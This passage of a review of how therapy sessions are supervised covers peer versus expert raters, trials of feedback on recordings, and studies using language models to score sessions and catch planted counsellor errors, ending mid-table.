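Comparing therapists' ratings of their own sessions with their peers' ratings helps isolate the advantage of being a listener, because both had the same training and used the same scale, but only the therapist had taken part in the conversation. Peers came closer to the experts on treatment skills at every stage. The difference was clearest for the drinking treatment in the last stage, where therapists rated themselves 0.30 points higher than the experts did and peers rated them only 0.09 points higher. On general skills, therapists and peers gave almost identical averages. Listening may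 make it easier to notice whether a therapist carried out the steps of a treatment, but help less in noticing a lack of warmth.

### What peers do without an expert

In a later trial in Goa, local mothers worked as therapists for women with depression during and after pregnancy. *Peer supervision for assuring the quality of non-specialist provider delivered psychological intervention* (Singla, Ratjen and colleagues) compares the scores that 26 of these therapists and their expert supervisors gave to 167 recorded sessions. Halfway through, the two groups' scores differed significantly. The supervisors then explained each scoring item again, gave some therapists individual feedback, and began pausing recordings to discuss them in parts. By the end, the difference was no longer significant.

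Pausing to discuss a recording is probably good teaching, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If an expert remarks that the therapist has just talked over the client, everyone will probably mark the therapist down. The mothers may have learned to notice such things themselves or just learned what the expert thought. When they rated 40 sessions again one to four weeks later, their new scores correlated with their old ones at only about .5.

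Their ratings did correlate with one outcome the treatment aimed to improve, which was how active clients were. In a sample of 44 clients, those whose therapists scored higher were more active three months after giving birth, with correlations of .31 to .38. The ratings did not predict depression at six months.

The mothers also met in small groups without an expert. They often found these meetings hard to attend and not very useful, and one said they didn't rate sessions there. A supervisor worried that peers might give wrong advice with no one present to correct it. Both the mothers and the supervisors generally preferred having an expert in the room.

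The lay therapists in the 2014 study were more enthusiastic about peer-led groups, which they said built their confidence. They had complained of "too much criticism" from experts. But peers also gave higher scores than experts did, so part of the appeal may have been that peers were easier on them.

### Reluctance to give the lowest score

Peers may notice an error and still not mark it. *Development of a scoring system for non-specialist ratings of clinical competence* (Kohrt, Ramaiya and colleagues, 2015) describes how this happened during the development of ENACT, a scale for health workers in Nepal. The health workers rated one another's role-plays with actors, and hardly anyone gave a 0. When asked why, they said it was unacceptable to give a colleague a 0. The researchers kept the written descriptions but changed the numbers from 0–2 to 1–3, and peers began to use the lowest score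 more often.

The option "not applicable" caused a more dangerous problem. When a health worker failed to cover safety and suicide, peers would mark that item as not applicable, so the score didn't reflect the omission. The researchers removed the option and wrote role-plays in which every item applied. A clinic can't remove the option for real sessions, because some items don't apply to some clients. But it could require reviewers to write down why they skipped an item, and never let them skip the item on suicide.

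When Kohrt and colleagues first asked raters to count behaviours such as open questions, experts had as much trouble as peers keeping count during a live role-play. The experts' ICC was higher than the peers' (.88 versus .67) partly because it averaged seven raters rather than three. For a single rater, the figures are about .51 for experts and .40 for peers. The two groups rated different role-plays, so even this smaller difference is uncertain.

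Newer versions of ENACT are better designed to catch harm. According to *Perspectives on competency-based feedback for training non-specialists to deliver psychological interventions*, the rater first ticks specific helpful and harmful behaviours, then gives each skill a level from 1 to 4. Any harmful behaviour puts the skill at level 1, however well the therapist did otherwise. This rule settles how to score a therapist who has both good and bad moments, a question on which Roth's experienced tutors disagreed.

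*Piloting competency assessments for an evidence-based brief psychological intervention with Arabic-speaking non-specialists* shows that individual ratings on such a scale can reveal problems that the average hides. The study assessed 13 helpers in Switzerland, nearly all of them Syrian refugees, who had been delivering a brief treatment for a year and a half. They averaged 2.97 out of 4, but 6 of the 195 individual ratings were at level 1. One of these was for lecturing a client with religious or legal arguments against self-harm, and another was for telling a client not to involve family in any way.

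The extra detail makes more work for the rater. Kohrt and colleagues had wanted a short scale that busy health workers would use. The version in *A mixed methods evaluation of a World Health Organization competency-based training package* has 15 skills with roughly 8 to 12 behaviours each, or 120 to 180 boxes in total. It also assigns level 2 both to skills the therapist didn't attempt and to weak attempts, so forgetting to ask about suicide could still look like a minor shortcoming.

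With training, people who have never used a rating scale can apply ENACT consistently. In *Improving inter-rater reliability of the enhancing assessment of common therapeutic factors (ENACT)*, Mwenge, Figge and colleagues (2022) trained lay counsellors in Zambia through teaching, practice at scoring role-plays, and feedback from a trainer. Their ICCs ranged from .71 to .89. The researchers trained nine people, chose the five most reliable as raters, and had the others act as clients. Clinics could also train several people and choose the most reliable raters, because an average therapist may turn out to be an unusually consistent rater.

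### How much clinical experience adds

Experience improves clinical judgement less than most clinicians believe. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies in which 4,607 clinicians made judgements about matters such as diagnosis and treatment. More experienced or more educated clinicians were only slightly more accurate (*d* = .12). Spengler and colleagues describe this as a gain of almost 13%, but the gain is relative. If the less experienced clinicians were right 47% of the time, the more experienced ones would be right about 53% of the time.

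*Experience in Clinical Judgment*, an update covering research from 1997 to 2010, found much the same, with a *d* of .16 across 6,685 clinicians. These clinicians were judging clients, whereas a supervisor also has to judge what a therapist did. Many of the studies also compared only people who had some training. One of the largest effects in the first review, a *d* of 1.71, came from a 1988 study that compared people with considerable clinical experience to people with none. Early training and experience may therefore matter most, and a trainee who reviews a fellow trainee already has some of both.

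The effect is probably small because therapists rarely find out whether they were right. People develop good intuition when a situation is fairly predictable and they see the results of their decisions. A supervisor who tells a trainee that a question was clumsy may never learn whether the client minded, so she can repeat the same misjudgement for years and grow more confident in it.

A supervisor's confidence is weak evidence that she is right. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* pooled 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small link between their confidence and their accuracy. If a confident supervisor and a hesitant trainee disagree about a recording, replaying the passage is a better way to settle it than deferring to the supervisor.

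Experience is also a poor measure of skill at therapy. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* notes that recent comparisons have generally not found better results for experienced clinicians' clients than for trainees' clients. So a study that finds no advantage for experienced raters hasn't shown that therapeutic skill is useless to a reviewer, because its raters may have had long careers but ordinary skill.

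The case for expertise is stronger when the client's problems are complicated. In a study reported in *Expertise in Clinical Psychology*, university students, trainee therapists and experienced therapists worked on the same difficult written case. The students recognised the client's depression and planned adequate general treatment for it, but did not deal properly with the borderline personality disorder and addiction. The trainees did best. Some experienced therapists produced nearly exemplary work, while others got the diagnosis wrong or planned treatment that didn't fit the information they had.

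*Clinical Reasoning*, a review of how psychologists think through a case, cites a study that distinguished experts from therapists who only had long experience. The experts explained clients' problems more fully than either the experienced therapists or the trainees. The review also describes other research in which trainees tended to ignore information that contradicted their first idea, or to interpret it to fit that idea. A trainee who has heard that a client's marriage is improving could easily take "It's fine. I'm used to it" as confirmation. An expert would be more likely to wonder why the client would need to get used to anything if her marriage were happier.

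### Which errors a trained equal can catch

Without catch rates for peers or experts, any division of the work between them is partly guesswork. Missing steps, such as the forgotten activity diary, are the safest errors to leave to peers, if they have a checklist and hear the whole session. Peers can also count open and closed questions if they can stop and replay the recording.

A peer should recognise the secret offer of a private phone number as a breach of ethics, but reporting a friend is difficult. A clinic could give the recording to a trainee who doesn't know the therapist, and use a form with direct questions about secrets and contact outside sessions. An expert should still decide what to do next, because the client may need protection and the therapist may have committed other breaches that aren't on the recording.

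The argument about promotions is a harder case. The Potsdam results suggest that students who learn the scale with good supervision can rate CBT skills about as experts do, at least in simple sessions. But a trainee who argues with his own clients may hear nothing wrong when a colleague does it. A reviewer from another programme, even one with no more experience, might be more likely to notice the arguing than a classmate who shares the habit.

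Catching missed signals probably requires an expert more often. Unsupervised students agreed poorly about empathy, and lay therapists rated general skills almost the same whether they had conducted the session or only listened to it. Even so, a single expert's empathy ratings in Potsdam had an ICC of only about .5. When a client's tone of voice matters a great deal, it would be sensible for two people to listen separately, whatever their seniority.

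Peers are least likely to notice when a therapist is working skilfully on the wrong problem, such as a client's worry about sleep when her main difficulty is her husband's temper. To catch this, a reviewer has to know the case, form an independent view of the client's main problem, and notice when the evidence points to a different one. Years in practice don't guarantee this ability, so a clinic should choose reviewers who have shown they have it, for example on recordings that a panel of clinicians has already discussed in detail.

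Some programmes start with experts and give peers more of the work later. In the trial described in *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)*, therapists who aren't mental health specialists score one of their own recorded sessions, and two to four peers and a clinical lead score it too. Peers take over more of the supervision as they gain experience. In India, some community health workers use a phone app called PEERS to record sessions and rate one another's work remotely. The app cost $130,027 to develop, according to Kamat, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the costs of developing a digital supervision tool*.

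Under this model, peers and experts submit their ratings before they meet, so peers can't copy the expert's opinion. The clinic can then see which faults only the expert noticed and train peers to listen for them. According to the Mental Health for All Lab's *Promoting Effective Mental Healthcare through Peer Supervision*, the PEERS project aims to test whether the app improves the therapy that health workers deliver and, ultimately, their patients' depression.

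## Whether reviewing recordings improves therapy

Suppose a supervisor hears a therapist argue that two promotions prove his client's fears wrong. The client benefits only if she raises it with the therapist, he asks better questions in later sessions, and those questions help. Nobody has measured how many errors therapy supervisors catch, and many supervisors hold back the criticism they do have. Several randomised trials have tested whether feedback on recordings makes therapists more skilled, but few have also measured results for clients. A systematic review, *Effectiveness of training methods for delivery of evidence-based psychotherapies*, found that only three of the studies it covered (11%) reported results for clients, and rated that evidence insufficient.

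### From feedback to skill

Motivational interviewing suits this kind of test because coders can count what a counsellor does right and wrong. In *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing*, Miller, Yahne and colleagues (2004) gave 140 addiction clinicians a manual and training videos and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group waited for further training, while the other four attended a two-day workshop. Afterwards, one of these four groups received written reports on how coders had scored their recorded sessions, one had up to six half-hour coaching calls with role-plays, one had both, and one had neither.

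Coaches discussed the scores only with clinicians who were getting both coaching and reports, so coaching alone was much like case discussion with some rehearsal added. The reports alone were a form of recording review by email. The table compares the groups before training and four months after the workshop. The rating, from 1 to 7, is for the overall spirit of motivational interviewing. Wrong moves, such as confronting the client, are shown as a share of all the moves that coders classed as fitting the method or going against it.

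| Group | Rating before | Rating at four months | Wrong moves before | Wrong moves at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual and videos only | 3.65 | 4.13 | 10.8% | 11.6% |
| Workshop | 3.29 | 4.14 | 16.5% | 9.6% |
| Workshop and reports | 3.82 | 5.13 | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 5.04 | 13.3% | 3.9% |
| Workshop, reports and coaching | 3.65 | 5.44 | 7.1% | 0.8% |

At four months, clinicians who had received reports scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who had only attended the workshop, and clinicians with coaching alone scored about 0.6 higher. But the workshop-only group had started lowest, and only 14 of its 24 members sent in a recording at four months. The four trained groups did not differ significantly on six measures analyzed together, after adjusting for their starting points (p = .735). The groups did differ in how many clinicians reached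 a standard of proficiency (p = .047), but that comparison included clinicians still waiting for their workshop.

The trial suggests that some kind of follow-up keeps skills from fading. It doesn't show that the follow-up needs a recording, since coaching without one did about as well. The scores may also overstate clinicians' usual skill, because Miller and colleagues asked them to send in a session that showed them at their best.

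In a CBT study, *Effects of competence feedback on therapist competence and patient outcome* (2021), Weck, Junga and colleagues made sure the feedback reached the therapist. They randomly assigned 67 trainees, who were treating 114 patients with major depression, to receive competence feedback or not. Their paper *Effects of Competence Feedback on Psychotherapy Trainees' Self-Perceived Competence, Professional Self-Confidence* describes the procedure. Licensed therapists watched videos of sessions 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 with each patient and wrote a report on each one. Each skill on the German version of the CTS got a tick if it scored above 4 and an exclamation mark otherwise, and trainees earned a smiley for each point gained. The reports also gave specific advice, such as cutting off an unproductive discussion sooner to leave time for homework.

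Trainees who received the reports improved significantly more on the CTS than those who did not. *Competence feedback improves CBT competence in trainee therapists* (Weck, Kaufmann and Höfling, 2017), an earlier pilot trial with 19 trainees, had suggested the same. But the reports gave trainees feedback on the same scale used to measure their progress, so some of the gain could come from learning what raters look for. This was the worry of the trainers who complained of students asking how to pass. The reports also didn't make trainees more open with their supervisors, so a clinic can't expect feedback on a few sessions to reveal what trainees conceal about the rest.

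A therapist who receives only a written report still has to work out how to behave differently. Martino, Gallon and colleagues (2008) divide supervision in motivational interviewing into observation, feedback and coaching, and some trials have combined all three. In *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, a supervisor coded a recording and then spent most of a half-hour phone call on role-plays based on passages from it. A counsellor who had confronted a client could practise a better response during the call.

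A supervisor who listens live can correct the counsellor during the session. In *Training Substance Abuse Clinicians in Motivational Interviewing Using Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing*, Smith, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) sent 97 drug counsellors to a two-day workshop. They then randomly assigned 32 to live remote supervision, 32 to supervision based on tapes, and 33 to no supervision. Both supervised groups practised on actors in five weekly sessions. Raters later scored the counsellors' sessions with real clients.

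Counsellors who had live supervision scored higher than those who had only the workshop on spirit (*d* = 1.01) and empathy (*d* = 0.74), and made fewer responses that went against the method. Live supervision was not clearly better than tapes. Counsellors in the live group offered more reflections per question, but those in the tape group were better at complex reflections, which add meaning to what the client has said. This may be because a quick prompt is enough to stop someone asking another question, whereas a subtle reflection takes thought, and a tape allows time for it.

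### From skill to recovery

To see whether better technique helped clients, Miller and colleagues coded how clients talked, because clients who talk about changing are more likely to change. They didn't track drinking or drug use. Four months after the workshop, clients responded significantly better than at the start only in the group whose clinicians had received both reports and coaching (p = .006). That group had 18 clinicians left, and its improvement doesn't establish that it did better than the other groups.

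Weck and colleagues found that patients' depression fell in both groups, with no sign of an extra benefit from feedback. Patients' relationships with their therapists also improved equally in the two groups. All the trainees had ordinary supervision after every fourth session, so the trial tested the effect of adding feedback to existing supervision. The trial was also fairly small, with 63 patients in one group and 51 in the other, and could easily have missed a real benefit of a third of a standard deviation.

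A weak link between competence and recovery would also explain the result. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, summarise several meta-analyses of that link. Therapists' competence correlated with patients' outcomes at .38 in CBT for depression and .24 in CBT for mixed disorders. Across different kinds of therapy, the estimates ranged from .03 to .17, and the lowest were too small to distinguish from zero. A correlation of .38 means that competence accounts for about 14% of the variation in outcomes, and .17 means about 3%. Meta-analyses have not found that adherence predicts outcomes.

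In Bergvall and colleagues' own study of 85 patients with depression or anxiety at two Stockholm clinics, neither therapists' competence nor their adherence predicted which patients did best. Patients improved a good deal (*d* from 0.80 to 1.36), and 76% of the therapists passed the CTS-R. But judging a therapist reliably may take 15 sessions or more, and an observer rated adherence from only one, the fifth, while the competence score came from one role-play with an actor. Nearly all the therapists were also licensed psychologists with similar training. A link might have shown up if the study had included some who were really bad at CBT.

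Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that skill helps patients, because patients also affect how skilled a therapist looks. Imel, Baer and Martino studied motivational enhancement therapy and found that the patient's motivation at the start of a session and number of days of drug use during treatment both predicted the therapist's adherence and competence scores. A patient who arrives ready to change may raise the therapist's score and also recover, without either causing the other.

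The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the Weck trial because earlier studies were only correlational and so could not show whether competence causes recovery, according to the DFG's *The importance of competence-feedback for therapy outcome*. Raising competence in a randomly chosen group can test this, but detecting a modest effect would take a very large trial. Suppose feedback raises competence by 0.8 standard deviations, and the correlation of .17 is entirely causal. Patients would then gain an extra 0.14 standard deviations on average, and a trial would need about 850 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gain. At a correlation of .38, it would still need about 170 in each group, and Weck and colleagues had 114 patients in total.

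### Case discussion against audio clips

*A randomized controlled effectiveness trial of training strategies in cognitive processing therapy* (Monson, Shields and colleagues, 2018) compared consultation with and without recordings and then measured clients' symptoms. It studied 134 therapists who had just attended a workshop on cognitive processing therapy, a structured form of CBT for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in which clients examine the beliefs that keep them stuck after a trauma. The therapists then treated 188 patients in the study.

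The researchers randomly assigned the therapists to three groups. The first had no consultation, only feedback on their work after the study period. The second had standard consultation, in which they discussed cases with an expert without playing recordings. The third had consultation that included listening to parts of recorded sessions.

Patients improved in all three groups. Scores on a PTSD checklist (range 17 to 85) fell by 19.64 points when therapists had standard consultation and by 10.54 points when they had none (p = .043). Results did not differ significantly between standard consultation and consultation that included listening to recorded sessions. Monson and colleagues concluded that training should include consultation, but that listening to sessions may be unnecessary, at least for highly structured treatments.

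This gives some support to case discussion, but the result for recordings is less conclusive than it sounds. Consultation with audio didn't differ significantly from no consultation either, as the systematic review notes. The trial is therefore compatible with recordings helping slightly, harming slightly or making no difference. If the changes in clients' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the difference between the two forms of consultation would be about 5 points either way, which is over half the gap between standard consultation and none. Allowing for clients who shared a therapist would make the margin wider.

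*A Glimpse into the "Black Box"* (Swanson, Song and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study of the same trial, describes the consultation. Four to six therapists joined an expert for an hour each week over six months, by telephone or online. In the audio group, therapists played a recording on about every other call, usually for 5 to 10 minutes. They chose a passage in which they had used a key skill or had struggled. Consultants asked for random passages only in later calls, and only if the therapist had no difficult moment to play.

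A therapist who presented on 13 of 26 calls would have played about one to two hours of therapy. Therapists in the audio group had about 22 sessions each with clients in the study, or nearly 19 hours if a session lasts 50 minutes. The consultant therefore heard between 6% and 12% of those sessions. The therapists had also chosen most of what they played, so the consultant would hear a mistake they hadn't noticed only by luck.

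Case discussion was also more thorough than its name suggests. The treatment manual sets out an agenda for every session, and consultants asked whether the key activities had taken place if the therapist didn't mention them. A consultant could therefore find out about a forgotten homework review without listening to the recording. With a less structured treatment, the consultant wouldn't know what to ask about.

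Therapists in every group had agreed to record all their sessions with at least two clients and to let raters listen. Those who did well enough could join a public list of approved providers. If people work more carefully when someone may be listening, this would have helped the therapists without audio consultation too.

### What helped on the calls

Swanson and colleagues examined which parts of consultation seemed to matter, using data on 60 therapists from the two consultation groups and 135 of their clients. After each call, consultants used a checklist to record what the group had done. Observers later rated a random sample of therapy sessions for adherence and competence.

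Clients improved more when their therapists had attended more consultation calls. Each additional call was associated with a further drop of about a third of a point on the PTSD checklist. Over 26 calls, that would come to 8 or 9 points, close to the difference between standard consultation and no consultation in the main trial. This similarity makes consultation a reasonable explanation for the extra improvement, though conscientious therapists may both attend more calls and do better therapy.

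None of the activities on the calls predicted adherence or competence, and playing recordings and getting feedback on them didn't predict clients' symptoms either. Discussing how to apply the treatment to individual cases came close to predicting improvement (p = .056). When the researchers then analyzed the activities in that category separately, one of them, discussing how to use specific strategies with a particular client, significantly predicted improvement (p = .039).

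This last finding needs another study to confirm it. The category contained five activities, and if none had any effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. Consultants also decided what to discuss as they went along, so they may have spent more time on strategies when a therapist's clients were already progressing and more on obstacles when they were not.

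Swanson and colleagues suggest that listening to recordings may have left the audio group less time for discussion. With two or three therapists playing clips, listening would fill 10 to 30 minutes of an hour's call. But by the end, members of the audio group had been present for an average of 48 discussion activities, against 44 in the other group. Their discussions may still have been shorter, because the checklist recorded whether an activity took place but not how long it lasted.

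Nearly all of the variation in adherence and competence was between sessions by the same therapist rather than between therapists, though some of that will be inconsistency among the raters. If a therapist's work varies this much, one good session is weak evidence that the next will be good. It is therefore a poor basis for a clinic to decide that a therapist can be left alone, and a reviewer looking for errors has to keep listening.

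Swanson and colleagues suspect that feedback would work better if raters scored whole sessions on a formal scale instead of commenting on a short clip. In the Weck trial, whole-session reports did raise competence, which fits that idea. *SMART Therapist Training*, a trial registered in 2025, is designed to test which parts of training in this treatment keep therapists faithful to it.

### Clients whose sessions nobody reviewed

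The best result for clients comes from a study at three US Army bases. Foa, McLean and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of a prolonged exposure workshop with and without consultation*, trained 103 therapists in prolonged exposure, a treatment in which people with PTSD confront memories and situations they have been avoiding. The researchers gave all the therapists a four-day workshop and randomly assigned 43 of them to a further six to eight months of weekly phone consultation with an expert, who watched videos of their sessions before each call.

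The experts watched only sessions with training cases. The researchers measured symptoms in 242 other patients, whose sessions nobody recorded. If these patients did better, their therapists must have applied something they learned from the training cases. Supervisors hope for this when they can hear only a fraction of a trainee's work.

Interviewers who didn't know which training a therapist had received found that symptoms fell faster among patients whose therapists had consultation than among those whose therapists had only attended the workshop (*d* = 0.66). The trial had no group that received consultation without video, so case discussion alone might have worked as well. The therapists with consultation also may not have become more skilful. They were more confident about using prolonged exposure and used it more often. Of their patients, 44% had at least one session of it, compared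 with 27% in the workshop-only group. Consultation may therefore have helped patients by persuading nervous therapists to try an effective treatment rather than by correcting their errors.

Therapists also invited their own patients into the study. Therapists who received consultation contributed an average of 1.6 patients each and the others 2.9, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't detect.

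Live observation may help clients as well. Swanson and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Funderburk and colleagues in which clients did better when consultants watched sessions live by video than when they consulted by telephone. Live consultants can both see the session and step in before it ends, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters. Stepping in could matter a great deal for an error like offering the client a private phone number, because the client may call it before the following week.

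### Harm that an average can hide

All these trials compare averages, and a rare error barely changes an average, even if it is serious. Suppose errors leave 2 in every 100 clients 20 points worse on the PTSD checklist. A reviewer who listened to every session and prevented all these errors would improve the average by 0.4 points. A trial the size of Monson and colleagues', with a margin of error of 5 points or more, would not detect the difference.

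Counting the harmed clients directly would be more sensitive but would still require a large trial. A trial would need about 2,300 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 2% to 1%. All the trials here were much smaller.

The trials also left out many of the clients for whom a missed signal is most dangerous. Monson and colleagues excluded people at imminent risk of suicide, and Foa and colleagues excluded those whose suicidal thoughts needed immediate attention. There were good ethical reasons for this, but it means the finding about audio clips comes from clients with whom a therapist had less opportunity to make a fatal mistake.

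Another gap in the data is clients who leave therapy, since they usually stop filling in checklists too. In Swanson and colleagues' data, 119 clients filled in the PTSD checklist at the first session and 80 at the twelfth. Some clients may have recovered early, and others may have given up after a therapist said something hurtful.

Competence scores have the same weakness, because a therapist can pass despite a serious mistake, and averaging scores over several sessions hides the mistake further. Feedback could raise the average by half a point without stopping a therapist from asking clients to keep secrets from the clinic.

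Auditing every session would also have drawbacks. Of the 130 patients whom Bergvall and colleagues invited, 18 declined because they were uncomfortable with recording, some because of the social anxiety they had come to the clinic to treat. If a clinic insisted on recording everyone, about one patient in seven might object, and a few might go without treatment. A fair trial of auditing would have to include those patients in its results.

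Researchers could test whether supervisors' feedback helps therapists correct particular errors, without waiting to see whether clients recover. A reviewer would listen to every session and list the errors. For minor ones, such as talking over the client or skipping the agenda, a computer would randomly decide whether the supervisor raises the error that week or later. Raters who didn't know which errors the supervisor had raised would then check whether each one recurred in the next session. If errors recur 50% of the time when the supervisor doesn't raise them and 35% of the time when the supervisor does, about 340 errors would be enough to detect the difference, or eight or nine from each of 40 therapists.

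Serious errors would have to stay out of the lottery, because no supervisor could ethically keep quiet about them. Researchers could instead record how long after each serious error the supervisor heard it, and how long after that somebody contacted the client. In Miller and colleagues' trial, clinicians usually waited four to six weeks for a report on a recording. That may be soon enough to teach someone to ask more open questions, but a client with a secret phone number needs help sooner.

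## Language models as reviewers of counselling sessions

A language model can read a transcript in seconds, so a clinic could in principle check every session the same day. Researchers can also have one model commit known errors and count how many another model finds, a method they have rarely used with human supervisors.

### Scoring real sessions

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on hour-long CBT sessions with people who had schizophrenia or another illness involving psychosis. Earlier programs had scored motivational interviewing and CBT using smaller neural networks and other statistical methods. A large language model can also quote the passage behind each score for a supervisor to check.

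The scale was a version of the CTS for psychosis, with 60 items in ten groups of six. An item gets 0 if the therapist wrongly left something out, and 1 if the therapist did it or had good reason not to. Because each 0 marks an omission, such as the forgotten activity diary, this test is closer to catching errors than a total CTS score is. Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the 318 usable sessions, including 10 that both rated.

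The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The highest kappa for any model was 0.50. Pillai and colleagues preferred a smaller model that reached 0.46, because it came closest to the experts' average score and a clinic could run it on its own computers without sending patients' words elsewhere.

They also report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of 0s the model scored as 0 and the share of 1s it scored as 1. The first share is the catch rate for omissions, and the second is 100% minus the false alarm rate. The preferred model's balanced accuracy was 0.72, so its catch rate was 44 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate (2 × 0.72 − 1 = 0.44). For example, if it caught 64% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the other items, then in a session with 15 omissions among the 60 items, it would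 find about 10 of them and raise 9 false alarms.

Even 0.72 is probably a little too high, because the researchers tried 45 combinations of three models, five ways of dividing up the items and three ways of reasoning, then chose the best one using the same 30 sessions that produced its score.

They asked the model for scores in different ways. In one version, it scored an item and then justified the score. In another, it quoted the relevant passages, compared them with the item, and then gave a score, which is close to Young and Beck's advice to human raters. Quoting first helped the largest model however the items were grouped, but it clearly helped the preferred model only when the items came in groups of six.

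A further version added a second model as supervisor. The supervisor read each rating, criticised how well the first model had applied the scale and supported its score, and sent the rating back for revision. This usually didn't help. Compared with quoting first alone, balanced accuracy fell in 9 of the 15 comparisons, stayed the same in 3 and rose in 3. All three gains came with the largest model. For the preferred model at its best setting, the supervisor's criticism lowered balanced accuracy from 0.72 to 0.65, so some of the revisions must have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

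Pillai and colleagues then ran the preferred model on 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which one therapist gave some patients CBT and others only supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored significantly higher on four of five CBT skills, though not on guided discovery. In the original sessions, scores for social skills training also rose in weeks 7 and 8, when the manual calls for it. The model can evidently distinguish between kinds of session, though a program that counted words like "homework" might also do this to some extent. It is a much easier task than finding the mistake in an otherwise good CBT session.

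The model also wrote feedback on the therapist's three weakest areas. Three mental health experts rated the feedback 4.62 out of 5 for being actionable, and over 4 for clarity and usefulness. None of these ratings measured whether the criticism was correct. A clear, practical suggestion about homework would not help if the therapist had set the homework properly and the model had missed it.

The models worked from transcripts, because the researchers hadn't kept the audio, so they couldn't pick up signals in a client's tone of voice.

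### A triage system for supervisors

Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, tried to recover such signals by adding sound and video. Their system is meant to show a supervisor which sessions to look at first. It can process a session in under 15 seconds, while they put the wait for a weekly supervision meeting at up to 72 hours.

The system was tested on 22 interviews from a public collection in which a virtual agent, not a therapist, screens people for distress. It identified reflective listening and open questions with 95.5% accuracy (21 of 22 interviews). But the answers counted as correct came from rules that searched the transcripts for word patterns, so the result shows that a language model can learn to imitate those rules, which can be run without one. Its accuracy in identifying risk, which matters more for triage, was 63.6% (14 of 22).

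The system decides how urgent a session is with a formula:

urgency = (0.40*R* + 0.35*S* + 0.25(1 − *E*)) × (1 + *v*)

Here *R* is the client's risk, *S* is the severity of symptoms and *E* is the therapist's experience, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term, *v*, goes up when the client's mood shifts sharply during the session or when the client's facial expression doesn't match what they say. It makes sense to include the therapist's experience, because a novice with a suicidal client needs help sooner than a veteran does.

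Sharma and colleagues give the example of a client who scores low for risk and severity (0.21 each) and whose face shows distress while she denies it. Her therapist has middling experience (0.5). The first bracket comes to 0.28, and the mismatch between her face and her words sets *v* at 0.4, which raises the total to 0.395. Sessions below 0.40 go into the routine queue, so hers would still go there. In the actual interviews, *v* never exceeded 0.02, so the test doesn't show whether this part of the system works. Risk and severity both came from the same depression questionnaire, which a clinic could read without a recording.

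Five licensed supervisors rated the system's reports at about 4 out of 5 for relevance, triage and usefulness. Sharma and colleagues call the accuracy figure a proof of concept and say they would need at least 500 sessions and more techniques before generalising from it.

### Errors planted on purpose

In both of these studies, the model could only be as accurate as the people or rules that labelled the sessions. Planting errors, as medical educators did in their scripted videos, avoids part of this problem. Xu, Lyu and colleagues planted errors on a large scale in *First, Do No Harm* (2025), the closest experiment so far to a test of whether a supervising model catches a weaker counsellor's mistakes. They posted the paper in August 2025 and have since revised it heavily.

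They were interested in ethical breaches that sound kind. In one example, a client says, "Sometimes I wonder if people would be better off without me." The novice counsellor answers, "You don't need to think that way. I'm sure your family loves you." The reply is warm, but it closes the subject when the counsellor should ask about suicide.

Clinical experts helped define 15 types of error that novices make, based on the APA's ethical principles, and a sixteenth category for exemplary practice. One type is cultural insensitivity, as when a counsellor tells a client who feels guilty towards her family to put herself first, without asking what family duty means to her. For each type, a language model played a novice told to keep making that error. Another played the client, using one of 106 case descriptions. Six conversations for each pairing of client and category gave 10,176 dialogues.

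Another model was then given the error the novice had been told to make in each dialogue. It reviewed the dialogue, quoted the offending sentences and wrote feedback. GPT-4o improved the feedback and checked it against criteria from two clinical psychologists, who rewrote any feedback that kept failing. After cleaning, 9,915 examples remained.

### One dialogue through the formula

Xu and colleagues divide the supervisor's job into three steps. Write *H* for the dialogue so far, *s* for the sentence at fault, *m* for the type of mistake and *f* for the feedback. The probability that the supervisor produces a particular combination of the three is

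P(*f*, *m*, *s* | *H*) = P(*s* | *H*) · P(*m* | *H*, *s*) · P(*f* | *H*, *s*, *m*)

The vertical bar means "given". The supervisor picks a sentence given the dialogue, then names the mistake given the dialogue and that sentence, and then writes feedback given all three.

Suppose the novice asks the client how her week has been, reassures her with the reply about her family, and then asks how she is sleeping. The supervisor might pick the reassurance as the breach with probability 0.8, the question about sleep with 0.15 and the opening question with 0.05. If it picks the reassurance, it might correctly call the breach a failure of non-judgment, rather than another type, with probability 0.6. Any exact wording of the feedback is very unlikely, so the last term is the chance of an adequate explanation, say 0.9. An adequate explanation would tell the novice that the client may hear "my feelings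 aren't welcome here" and say no more about dying.

The chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43. This supervisor would catch the error four times out of five but give completely correct supervision less than half the time. That gap matters less than it seems if the explanation is good, because a novice can learn not to cut off a client's hint about suicide without knowing what the mistake is called. But if the supervisor picks the question about sleep, the remaining steps address the wrong sentence, and even well-written feedback will mislead the novice.

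The equation is the chain rule of probability and holds for any supervisor, but starting with a sentence is a design choice. It suits mistakes in what a counsellor says, but not omissions. If a counsellor never goes back to the activity diary, no sentence contains the mistake, and the supervisor can at best quote the remark the counsellor used to move on.

### How many planted errors the models found

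The first version of the paper compared several models before and after training on these dialogues. In the table, "errors found" is the share of sentences labelled as errors that the model flagged, averaged over dialogues. "Correct flags" is the share of flagged sentences that were labelled as errors. The last column shows how often the model flagged all the labelled sentences and no others.

| Model | Error type named correctly | Errors found | Correct flags | Exactly right |
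|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 90% | 62% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 95% | 60% | 13% |
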